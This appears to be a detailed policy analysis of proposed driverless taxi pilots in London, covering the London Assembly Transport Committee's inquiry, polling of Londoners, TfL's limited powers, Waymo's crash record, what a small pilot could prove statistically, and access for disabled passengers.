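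London Assembly members had already questioned TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, in March. They held hearings on 9 June and 14 July, the second with two TfL directors, and invited written evidence. The Assembly says they also heard from operators, the taxi and private hire trades, the Department for Transport, and experts from San Francisco and Oslo. One witness was Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there and who questioned the operators' safety claims.

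The committee heard from a good range of witnesses, but none could describe a driverless taxi service in Britain, because there wasn't one. The committee had to rely on foreign experience, supervised tests and forecasts.

Before the inquiry began, the committee's chair, Caroline Russell, had already told the government in *Consultation response on automated passenger services permitting scheme* of her "overriding concern" that supporting automated vehicles "simply bakes in priority for motor vehicles" over walking and cycling. No safety record could answer that objection, which applies equally to an Uber with a human driver. But she was one member of a cross-party committee, and its report covers much more than her objection to cars.

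### What the committee recommended

Most of the advice to TfL was about its draft guidance on when to consent to a permit. The committee wanted TfL to set strict safety standards, monitor how many miles companies' cars drive empty and make the companies share data. It also wanted companies to have clear plans for serving disabled people, protecting passengers and working with the emergency services. It said TfL should seek funding and a fair transition for private hire drivers, who had told members they feared for their livelihoods.

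EconoTimes reports that the committee's main request was for ministers to let TfL issue and withdraw permits, and set limits on fleets, when the full regulations under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take effect. The committee described the current system as an interim arrangement for the first small trials, so it was not asking ministers to redesign the pilot scheme.

Until the law changes, the committee wanted TfL to consider each application "very carefully", but it did not tell TfL to refuse them all. The drivers' union IWGB does want them refused, and in *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026) it told supporters that Khan and Lord "have the power to say no". The union is right about passenger services, so its case does not depend on a transfer of powers.

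### Whether London needs the services

Thomas Ableman, a former strategy director at TfL, told the committee that people were wrong to ask first whether the cars are safe. He worried that by always starting there, "we therefore move away from the question of whether they are useful" (GB News, *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*). He wanted London rather than companies to decide how to use the technology, and pointed to Oslo as an example.

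The committee similarly wanted London to start with "the transport problems it is trying to solve" and then consider what the technology could do about them.

The reasoning is that London's road space is scarce, and a driverless taxi takes up as much of it as any other car. The city already has buses, trains and more than 100,000 private hire drivers. A robotaxi that was as safe and convenient as an Uber might make money for its owner without benefiting anyone else, and it would delay passengers on the bus stuck behind it. On this view, a company asking for space on the road should first show how the city would benefit.

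Supporters can reply that Britain does not usually ask new businesses to prove that the public needs them. A new minicab firm doesn't have to show that London is short of minicabs, and people who choose to pay for a robotaxi presumably find it useful. But the fare does not account for delays to everyone else, which is why cities regulate traffic.

If TfL refused every driverless service until someone had shown that they benefit London, nobody could collect the evidence there. The committee's members seem to have recognised this, since their demand for figures on empty miles makes sense only if some cars are running. The lack of evidence is therefore a better argument for a small, closely measured pilot than for a ban. It is also a good argument against letting the fleet grow before the figures are available, but TfL has limited power over that growth.

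Business groups were much keener. BusinessLDN (2026), which speaks for London employers, told the committee that the city should take the chance to lead in "responsible deployment" and called for a clear route to market. techUK (2026), the technology trade body, predicted in July that London would have self-driving passenger services that year if TfL approved "the pilot applications now under consideration". No London operator had formally applied by then, so techUK was probably counting proposals companies were still discussing with officials.

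### What Londoners told YouGov

The committee also commissioned a poll. According to GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), YouGov questioned 1,053 adult Londoners online between 12 and 19 June and weighted the answers to represent the city's adults. (The GLA is the Greater London Authority, made up of the Mayor and the Assembly.) YouGov described autonomous passenger vehicles as self-driving cars "operated for a ridesharing company", also known as driverless taxis or robotaxis, and then asked whether people supported or opposed the vehicles' use in London "in principle".

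| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly support | 7% |
| Tend to support | 22% |
| Neither support nor oppose | 23% |
| Tend to oppose | 19% |
| Strongly oppose | 23% |
| Don't know | 6% |

In total, 42% of the Londoners polled were opposed and 29% were in favour. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points on each figure, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. More than half of opponents were strongly opposed, while only about a quarter of supporters were strongly in favour. Still, most respondents did not say they were opposed, and 29% had no view either way.

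Men, people aged 35 to 49, Asian Londoners, private renters and people in inner London were more likely to be in favour. When asked whether they would use the vehicles, 29% of respondents thought it likely and 61% thought it unlikely.

Russell called the strength of opposition "concerning" in the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026) and urged the Department for Transport and TfL to take the results seriously. They should, but the question was broad. It did not mention the safety checks a car must pass or how small the first fleets might be. Someone who would accept 20 cars in one borough but not 5,000 across London could not say so. YouGov also asked before Wayve and Uber began selling supervised rides in September, so few people in London could have tried anything similar.

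YouGov also did not ask who should make the decision. Wright concludes that the committee's approach "seems to have the support of Londoners", but the poll supports only its caution. If anything, the answers about people's concerns do not fit well with the case for local control. Respondents could choose up to three concerns, and the most common were how a vehicle would cope with unexpected situations (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). Those are mostly matters for the national agencies that test the cars. Only 25% chose job losses and 6% congestion, which are local effects that a city is better placed to manage.

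An earlier survey suggests that London is warier of robotaxis than most other European capitals. Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* (2026) reported in January that 38% of Londoners were opposed, tied with Madrid for the highest share among the nine capitals surveyed. Across all nine, 37% were in favour and 35% against. Clean Cities campaigns on urban transport, and its pollster may have worded the question differently, so the rise from 38% to 42% is not good evidence that opposition was growing.

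### What TfL can and cannot do

TfL has a veto at the start but little formal power afterwards. Christina Calderato, its director of strategy, told the committee that TfL could not put conditions on a permit because it does not issue the permit. She said TfL had "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street".

That is a big change from how TfL regulates an ordinary private hire company.

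| Decision in London | Ordinary private hire service | Driverless private hire-like service |
|---|---|---|
| Letting it start | TfL grants the licences | DVSA grants the permit, if TfL consents |
| Setting conditions | TfL | DVSA |
| Limiting the fleet | TfL has no general power | TfL can refuse the number proposed, or later additions |
| Suspending or ending it | TfL | DVSA, after hearing from TfL |

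Uber's history in London shows why TfL values the powers it would lose. In 2017 TfL refused to renew Uber's operator's licence, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes. Uber changed its practices, and in 2018 a court gave it a 15-month licence with conditions. TfL could press for changes even after Uber became popular because TfL still controlled the licence. With a driverless service, TfL would have to persuade DVSA to act.

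Calderato slightly overstated the problem, however. UK government guidance gives TfL a say whenever a company wants to add vehicles, and normally before DVSA suspends or withdraws a permit. But TfL has no way to act alone when something goes wrong.

The council that raised this problem in the Department for Transport's consultation also asked when it could withdraw its consent and whether the permit would then stop having legal effect. The department kept its original approach.

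Another gap is that the permit system, and with it TfL's veto, applies only to passenger services. *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*, a local news report from July 2026, notes Lord's warning that companies could run driverless shopping and food deliveries without TfL's approval, though a delivery van can block a bus lane as effectively as a taxi.

### Bargaining before consent

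In response to the complaint about conditions, the government says TfL can ask the company for changes before the formal six-week period begins, and refuse consent if the company won't make them.

TfL should be in a strong position. All three known operators want the London market, and Waymo offered to "earn" the city's consent in its September document, "Vision for London". A company that has spent months preparing a safety case will not want to lose its permit over a few streets or an extra monthly report.

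Wright thinks it unclear whether anyone could enforce the resulting promises, and much depends on their wording. If the company commits in its application to running no more than 30 cars and keeping them away from a particular station in the rush hour, DVSA can check whether it has complied, and a broken promise can be grounds for suspending the permit. If the company promises only to "work to minimise" empty driving, there is little to enforce. Either way, DVSA would decide whether to act, and it might care less than TfL about a crowded station forecourt.

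The short permits planned for the pilots reduce this risk, because TfL should have a say when they come up for renewal. A local authority said in the consultation that renewal should be a "substantive, evidence-based review" of whether the operator had kept its commitments. If renewals worked that way, TfL would have frequent chances to object, but a bad deal would matter much more once permits last longer.

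Companies also need to know what TfL wants. In July, TfL sources told reporters that guidance would appear "shortly", but there was no sign of it in early December. This weakens TfL's argument for more power, since it already has a veto and has been slow to explain how it would use it. Published guidance would help both business groups, which want a clear route to market, and the committee, which wants strict criteria.

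### A cap on the fleet

On 1 November the *Guardian* reported that Khan was lobbying for TfL to get more powers over automated vehicles, according to EconoTimes. He raised the possibility of capping their numbers because of their possible effects on congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods. The newspaper gave no figure for the cap or timetable for his request.

TaxiPoint's *Autonomous vehicle threat to 120,000 London private hire drivers raised* reports that Khan called the technology both a major opportunity and a challenge for the city. If he wanted no driverless taxis, he would have little use for a cap, because TfL can already refuse them.

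TfL can use its existing veto as a partial cap on the number of cars. If it consents to a permit for 30 cars and the company later wants 60, the company needs TfL's consent again, and TfL can refuse. This works only if the permit states a number. If the permit only describes a model of car, the company could argue that it already covers extra cars of that model, so TfL would need to insist on a number before consenting.

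Limiting the total across all companies would be harder. TfL could refuse any application that took London above, say, 500 cars. But public bodies in Britain generally have to consider making exceptions to their policies, so a company could go to court if TfL applied the limit rigidly. TfL also couldn't make an operator reduce its fleet partway through a permit if traffic turned out worse than expected. A cap written into law would solve the first problem, and could solve the second if it let TfL lower the limit later.

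The committee had earlier asked the government to let TfL cap ordinary private hire vehicles too, in recommendations published by the London Assembly. This is consistent, since a car with a driver takes up the same space. For the same reason, a cap on robotaxis alone would be hard to justify as a way to reduce congestion. If London limited driverless cars to 500 but set no limit on ordinary private hire cars, the policy would mainly protect drivers' jobs. That may be a good reason for a cap, but ministers should then defend the policy on those grounds.

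The supervised Wayve and Uber service complicates the argument because TfL has limited it to 15 cars. TaxiPoint asks whether this limit is just a condition of one short trial or shows that TfL already has some power to restrict private hire numbers. If TfL does have that power, taxi drivers will want to know why it never used it on Uber's ordinary fleet.

### San Francisco's experience

San Francisco had no equivalent of TfL's veto. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company can run driverless cars on public roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company can charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and its rival Cruise sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the city's transport agencies and fire department.

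That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. One reason it gave was that the company had misrepresented safety information.

Under the British rules, TfL could have prevented the August expansion by refusing its consent, so London does have control over the decision that mattered most to San Francisco, despite the complaint that it has none. By October, though, TfL would have been waiting, much as San Francisco was, for another authority to take the cars off its streets.

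Supporters of central control can point out that the state regulator did act. Whether three weeks was quick enough depends on what a city would have done instead. A local power to suspend a service for a few days while the national agency investigated would deal with this problem without giving the city control of all licensing.

### Whether ministers should give up the permit

Lord told the committee in March that the government risked "cutting across" London's devolved powers, because the Department for Transport might end up with more control over automated vehicles than TfL. OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord* described how the veto would work as "still in contention" at the time. In July, Russell said the government appeared to have "stepped in on London's devolved powers".

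A department spokesperson replied that no permit could be issued in London without TfL's consent, and that Parliament had fully scrutinised the Act containing this rule. Connick had told the committee in June that the arrangement also lets local bodies influence how the services fit their road networks and transport strategies.

The government's arguments about national consistency and expertise apply mainly to the VCA's work on the driving system, but the committee wants TfL to take over the passenger permit. TfL could license the service and limit its size while the VCA still decided whether the car can drive itself. TfL already regulates a huge private hire trade, so it has more relevant experience than most councils.

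The argument for national control is stronger outside London, where few councils could run their own permit system. Ministers could give the powers only to large transport authorities, or keep permits national and let local bodies attach a few conditions on things like fleet size and pick-up points. The second option would resolve most of TfL's complaints with much less upheaval.

Either change may need more than the regulations planned for 2027. Section 85 of the Act, as passed, is written for a national authority to grant permits. Giving TfL that power outright would probably take a new Act, although ministers might be able to let TfL do some of the work on their behalf, as DVSA does now.

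Wright thinks the committee's case should appeal to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a former Mayor of Greater Manchester who supports devolution. By early December 2026 his government had not publicly accepted or rejected the committee's request. The clearest official statement was still Connick's June letter, which ruled out any immediate change.

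## Would driverless services make London's roads safer?

Several studies have found that Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than ordinary drivers in the American cities where they operate. This is the strongest evidence in the safety case for Britain's pilots, but it comes from one company and from streets unlike London's. British ministers have often cited a figure about human error, which is much weaker evidence.

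### The 88% figure

Lightwood told Parliament that human error contributed to 88% of road collisions, and that self-driving vehicles could therefore make the roads safer (*Driverless Vehicles*, 2025).

The figure most likely comes from the forms that police officers fill in after a collision. Officers choose from a list of possible causes and give their opinion soon after the event, usually without a detailed investigation. Stanford CIS (2013), an American research centre on law and technology, counted 78 causes on the British list, most of them suggesting human error.

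On average from 2013 to 2022, police recorded an error or reaction by a driver or rider in 67% of collisions, behaviour or inexperience in 24%, and impairment or distraction in 15%, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. These categories overlap, so the 88% figure is probably the share of collisions in which police recorded at least one human failing. The share also depends on what counts as an error. A British study from 1980 reached 95% by including pedestrians' mistakes.

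Self-driving taxis would not prevent as many as 88% of collisions. If a speeding van hit a taxi whose driver did nothing wrong, the police would record human error, but replacing the taxi driver with software would not stop the van from speeding. Other crashes have several causes, such as a driver who looks too late at a badly designed junction. Software can fail too, and Robohub's *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (2014) points out that automation moves some of the error from drivers to designers.

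According to Insurance Journal (2020), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, estimated how many crashes would be avoidable if every vehicle drove itself. They assumed that the software would prevent crashes caused only by a failure to see a hazard, and crashes involving a driver who was drunk, drugged or asleep. Those made up about a third of the total. The rest involved mistakes such as misjudging a gap or driving too fast for the conditions, which software could also make.

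Waymo's cars have since done much better than that estimate, even while sharing the road with human drivers. The estimate probably understated how many crashes software could learn to avoid. Either way, the share of crashes that involve human error is a poor guide to how many crashes driverless cars would have, and the only way to find out is to count those crashes.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes their crash rates and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

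| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Waymo's figure includes every injury crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with its car in traffic, whoever was at fault. The injured person could be anyone involved, including a pedestrian or someone in another car.

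The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official traffic estimates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, the American equivalent of motorways. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because busy central streets usually have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

American officials estimate that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them, which makes its own cars compare better. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The company makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries, and its advantage there is at least as large.

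Waymo's researchers used the same approach in a peer-reviewed article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The biggest difference was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also lower by statistically significant amounts. None of the 11 crash types had a significantly higher rate.

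Waymo has not driven far enough to report a separate result for deaths. Its published rates imply about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. That is strong evidence of an improvement, but three crashes are too few to give a precise rate.

Waymo's main comparison also does not adjust for when its cars are on the road, although people crash more often at night, especially at weekends. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have combined crash records with detailed traffic data to produce human crash rates by hour and day, which could eventually make the comparison fairer.

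### Studies from outside the company

IIHS's own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports, then read the rest to decide which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation switched on.

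Sixty-four of those crashes involved a driverless Waymo car, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. For crashes with injuries it was 81% lower, almost the same as in the company's own analysis.

The agreement is reassuring. IIHS analysed the data independently, but both teams used mileage that Waymo had supplied and crash reports that it had filed with the federal regulator. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also notes that the study covered no freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes.

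Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. This could explain part of the reduction in injuries, but not the reduction in crashes that set off airbags, since Waymo says its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

IIHS found that Waymo had a much smaller advantage in San Francisco, where its rate of police-reportable crashes was 35% lower, than in Phoenix, where it was 76% lower. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven few miles there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes people report. Waymo's own page shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both figures could be right, since the IIHS figure includes minor collisions and Waymo's doesn't. San Francisco is denser than Phoenix and more like London, so British officials should want to know why the results there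 differ so much.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, conducted by Waymo and researchers at the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety aids, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

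### Average drivers and professional drivers

All these studies compare Waymo mainly with ordinary motorists, including drunk and distracted ones. British officials will require a system to match a competent and careful driver, which is a higher standard. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Instead, it uses simulations to compare its software with an attentive driver.

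A robotaxi in London would also often replace a licensed private hire driver, who may be safer than the average motorist. A Hunter College study found that New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers were 14 times safer than the city's average driver, according to TWU, an American transport workers' union. Witherite Law, an injury law firm, reports that Waymo's nationwide rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes was 1.5 times that of those New York drivers.

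The objection is fair, but the figures should be treated with caution. The study compares drivers in New York with Waymo cars in other cities, and Waymo has had so few serious crashes that one or two more would change the ratio considerably. A fourteenfold gap between two groups of human drivers is also large enough to suggest that differences in the data explain some of it. Waymo says no public data is good enough to compare its cars with taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crashes. For London, the most useful comparison would be with private hire cars on the same streets, including the miles they drive between passengers.

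The effect on the whole city also depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. If robotaxis replace minicabs and have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would reduce the total number of injury crashes even if they drove twice as far as the minicabs. But if their passengers would otherwise have taken the Tube, every robotaxi mile adds some risk to the roads. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that its service could not increase the total number of crashes unless it raised overall traffic by more than 80%.

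### Freeways, recalls and blocked streets

Waymo had a good crash record in 2026, but its cars failed in other ways. On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It had already suspended them once that year, according to Highways News' *Transport adviser issues driverless taxi safety warning*.

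The ban did not cover city streets, where Waymo was still running on 18 November. By the end of the month the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The crash figures leave out freeways and count only collisions, so the freeway incidents do not contradict them. But the incidents showed that the cars can fail to recognise a closed road, which could also cause trouble on London's streets, where there are many roadworks. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars kept meeting new situations as the company expanded to 15 American cities.

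Crash figures also leave out some of the danger that a hesitant car creates. Waymo's comparison includes a crash if a van runs into the back of its stopped car, but not if a lorry hits a cyclist who has swerved around the car, because nothing touched Waymo's vehicle. Police records treat human drivers in much the same way, so the comparison is consistent, but it could miss a problem that is more common with driverless cars.

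Jeff Tumlin, who questioned the operators' safety claims before the London Assembly Transport Committee, dealt with stopped driverless cars as San Francisco's transport director. In an interview republished by Pocket, he recalled telling the head of Cruise that he did not expect robotaxis to be perfect, but that he couldn't have dozens of them immobilised and blocking his train lines. He also wanted better data. KTVU's *SFMTA asks for more data, slower expansion of driverless cars* reported that his agency urged California to collect more before letting the fleets grow.

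Waymo has published a lot of data since then, and its injury record is now hard to dismiss. Tumlin's concern about blocked streets has held up better. On 28 July 2026 San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, backed a proposal in Congress to regulate driverless cars, especially around emergency crews. Traffic jams on 4 July and an earlier power cut had turned some residents against the cars, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

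### Ambulances, fire engines and police cordons

A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two themselves. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

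Human drivers also make mistakes when traffic lights fail, but cars that share software can all make the same mistake at the same moment. They may also all request help at once, and remote staff who can easily deal with a few cars may be unable to deal with hundreds. A British pilot with 15 taxis would be very unlikely to block a city in this way.

A self-driving car can still do harm by getting in the way. The Verge Today reported that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. Delays like this rarely appear in the federal crash reports because they don't involve a collision.

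The Department for Transport has tried to prepare for such problems in its guidance for British emergency services. A pilot vehicle must recognise and obey directions from anyone with legal authority to direct traffic, including police officers and workers at roadworks. These can include sirens, blue lights and hand signals. As part of the safety case, assessors will examine how the vehicle reacts to emergency vehicles.

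The department expects each company to provide an emergency contact, and recommends that someone be available whenever its vehicles are operating or parked in a public place. It also expects companies to train emergency crews, for example in how to stop a vehicle from moving.

Pilot cars do not have to carry an external sign that they drive themselves. Most will have visible sensors, but so do test cars with safety drivers. Police officers will be able to look up the number plate, and the department recommends that companies give emergency services a list of plates. Firefighters arriving at a smoking car may have little time to check the plate.

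Much of this guidance is advice, although officials can turn parts of it into conditions of the special order or permit. It sets no limit on how long the emergency contact may take to answer or how long a stalled car may block a road. Emergency services do not have to take part in the planning. If London gets a pilot, a maximum time for clearing a blocked road would be an obvious condition to add.

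Emergency workers may also hesitate to move a stalled car, because anyone who takes manual control becomes liable for its movements until they hand control to someone else or back to the system. The law treats any driver this way, but a paramedic may not want to take responsibility for an unfamiliar vehicle while a patient is waiting.

The National (2026) reported in March that London's police commissioner wanted reassurance from Waymo that its taxis would get out of the way in an emergency. On 22 April a Waymo test car drove through a police cordon in Harlesden, north-west London, while officers were investigating a stabbing. According to DM News, Waymo said a human was in full control. The incident is therefore not evidence about the software, but the freeway incidents in California show that driverless cars can make the same kind of mistake.

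### Whether American results would transfer

The London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that American results would apply on London's complicated road network. TaxiPoint reports that Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, told the Assembly "an awful lot of work" remained to establish whether the vehicles have a net safety benefit. Some of the reasons for Waymo's low crash rate would apply in London, but others might not.

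Software does not get drunk, text or fall asleep, and developers can make it keep to the speed limit. Its sensors can cover every direction at once. These advantages should help in any city. Highways News reported that Mr Brennan, a Westminster transport adviser, thought they made driverless cars likely to be safer than human drivers, although he had serious concerns about the cars.

Predicting what other people will do depends more on the place. Pedestrians in London can legally cross most roads wherever they like, and the Highway Code tells drivers turning into a side street to give way to people waiting to cross it. Brennan asked how the taxis would deal with cyclists "weaving" through queues. On many residential streets, parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, so two drivers who meet must work out who will reverse, often with a flash of the headlights or a wave. The data used to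 train software on wide American streets may include little of this.

In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) described overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street. He thought it could not determine whether a parking car was in its way. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic and this is one anecdote, but it fits the evidence the Transport Committee heard about hesitant cars.

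Driving on the left is a simpler problem, because the rule is always the same. The developer still has to adapt and test everything that depends on it, including where the software checks for oncoming traffic. Turning right in London means crossing the opposite lane, as turning left does in America. O'Malley (2026) reports in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric* that a Waymo car collided with an oncoming motorbike while turning right off the Old Kent Road on 27 June 2026. One collision cannot show that the cars are dangerous, although many people online took it as proof. Officials should still check how the software handles this kind of turn.

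London also has a different mix of crashes. Collisions between vehicles at junctions account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates it has avoided. Traffic is slower in much of London, so there may be fewer violent junction crashes to prevent. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up most of the people killed or seriously injured in the capital, but they were involved in only about a fifth of the injury crashes in the human-driver data Waymo uses for comparison.

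This difference does not necessarily count against Waymo. Its cars had 24 injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, where human drivers would have had about 201. That 88% reduction is slightly better than the overall figure. If the software protected each group equally well in London, the different mix of crashes would not worsen its record. However, it is uncertain whether the software can predict what cyclists will do in London as well as it does in Phoenix.

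American results are even less useful for judging Waymo's competitors. Wayve has carried paying passengers only with a driver at the wheel, and its software, unlike Waymo's, works without detailed maps. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for any American company except Waymo because the others did not publish their driverless mileage. It attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise, but nobody outside the company could tell whether that was high or low for the distance driven.

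*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, which can be done without the missing mileage figures. It can cover every company that files federal reports, but it cannot show which company's cars crash more often.

Systems in the same technical category can differ enormously. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system designed to drive without supervision in certain conditions, using simulations and a test track at the University of Michigan. The system passed only 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average. It isn't one of the systems heading for London, and the tests didn't involve real taxi journeys. But the study shows why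 the VCA has to assess each developer's system separately.

### What a small pilot could prove

If a company ran 15 driverless taxis in London and each drove 50,000 miles a year, together they would cover 750,000 miles. A first year without injury crashes would prove very little about their safety.

If the fleet drove 750,000 miles in a year without an injury crash, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence would be about 4 injury crashes per million miles. This comes from a simple statistical rule, which divides 3 by the number of miles driven. At that rate, the fleet would average three injury crashes a year, and the chance of having none would be only about 5%.

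For comparison with that limit, human drivers in Great Britain had about 104,000 injury collisions over 334 billion vehicle miles in 2023, according to official statistics. That is roughly 0.3 collisions per million miles. London's rate is a little over 1, because its streets are busier and more people walk and cycle on them.

Those rates count collisions, but a company counts how often its own vehicles are involved. If two cars collide, the official total rises by one, although two vehicles have crashed. Waymo warns that ignoring this makes a driverless fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is, since American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If the British average is similar, a typical vehicle in London is involved in about 2 injury collisions per million miles, compared with between 0.5 and 0.6 nationally.

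A year with no injury crashes would therefore be consistent with a fleet twice as dangerous as the average London vehicle. Fifteen ordinary cars covering the same distance would average 1.5 injury crashes a year and have none in about 22% of years. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to provide stronger evidence of its safety, taking the London rate of 2 as the human average.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed | Time for 15 cars |
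|---|---|---|
| No worse than average, if it has no injury crashes at all | 1.5 million | 2 years |
| Safer than average, if its true rate is 80% lower | About 3.2 million | More than 4 years |
| Safer than average, if its true rate is 50% lower | About 10 million | About 13 years |
| No worse than the British average for deaths, if nobody dies | About 600 million | About 800 years |

In the second and third rows, the company has roughly an 80% chance or better of proving its case. The first row is harder than it looks, because even a fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes than average would have only a 55% chance of driving 1.5 million miles without any. The last row, which uses Britain's rate of about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, shows why Waymo still has no separate result for deaths after 271 million miles.

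All these estimates depend on a fair comparison. The police never hear about many minor injuries, while a permit holder has to report them. Officials would need to adjust for that, as Waymo does, or the driverless cars would look worse than they are. If a company operates only in central London, officials should also compare its cars with other vehicles there. The higher the human crash rate, the shorter the distances in the table would be.

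The 15 taxis would prevent only about one injury crash a year, even if Waymo's full 82% reduction applied in London and every mile they drove replaced a mile in an ordinary car.

A small pilot could still expose a very bad system quickly. Fifteen taxis that crashed as often as Autoware did in its tests would have about six crashes on the first day. The pilot could also measure events much more common than injuries, such as hard braking, wrong turns into closed roads, stops that block traffic and calls for remote help. Fifteen cars would probably produce enough of these in a few months to show whether the software was improving, although nobody knows exactly how well such events predict serious crashes.

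Officials could also combine British evidence with a company's earlier record. Insurers have a similar problem when a driverless fleet moves to a new area, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies a standard actuarial method to it. The insurer relies mainly on the old record at first, then gives more weight to local results as the miles accumulate. If officials accepted that Waymo's American experience was relevant, the company could make a convincing case with fewer London miles than the table indicates. A company with no driverless record would have to rely on its first 750,000 miles alone.

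## Disabled passengers and personal safety without a driver

Ministers expect self-driving services to help disabled and older people travel independently. Someone with epilepsy or failing eyesight who cannot hold a driving licence could go out at any hour without asking a relative for a lift. But taxi drivers also guide passengers to the car, lift luggage, unfold ramps, secure wheelchairs and notice when someone is ill or frightened. A company that removes the driver has to find another way to do these jobs.

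### Who gains from the present cars

People who can't drive but can get in and out of an ordinary car unaided have the most to gain. They include many blind people, as long as they can find the car and its door.

Driverless taxis would also spare some blind people a common form of discrimination. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026), Rensa Gaunt of the campaign group Inclusion London says some taxi drivers wrongly refuse to carry guide dogs, and calls the removal of that risk "an exciting prospect". Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University in Indiana, has seen drivers turn away even wheelchair users who could fold their chairs and move to a seat themselves. The British government acknowledged in its reply to the Transport Select Committee (2025) that disabled people still face refusals and missed assistance on public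 transport. Driverless taxis should therefore be compared with the service disabled people actually get, which is often poor.

Wheelchair users who can move to a car seat gain less from a driverless taxi, because somebody has to put the chair in the boot. Those who must stay in their wheelchairs, as many users of heavy powered chairs do, gain nothing from an ordinary car. Neither Wayve's Mustangs nor Waymo's Jaguars have a ramp.

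Gaunt also stressed that many disabled people rely on a driver's help. She said train operators had cut staff to save money, which made assistance harder to get, and she did not want the same to happen with taxis. London's supervised service still has drivers, so it cannot show how disabled passengers would manage without one.

In some American cities, Waymo sends passengers who need to stay in their wheelchairs an accessible vehicle with a human driver. They reach their destination, but without the independence that the company advertises to everyone else. TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards* reports that Hina Bokhari, a London Assembly member, has pointed to claims that some operators abroad carry wheelchair users for free, but it does not name the operators or give passenger numbers.

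California's Public Utilities Commission requires companies that sell driverless rides to report how many wheelchair-accessible rides they provide. The British pilots would need the same figure, along with how many such rides were requested and how long passengers waited, to show whether wheelchair users were getting a comparable service.

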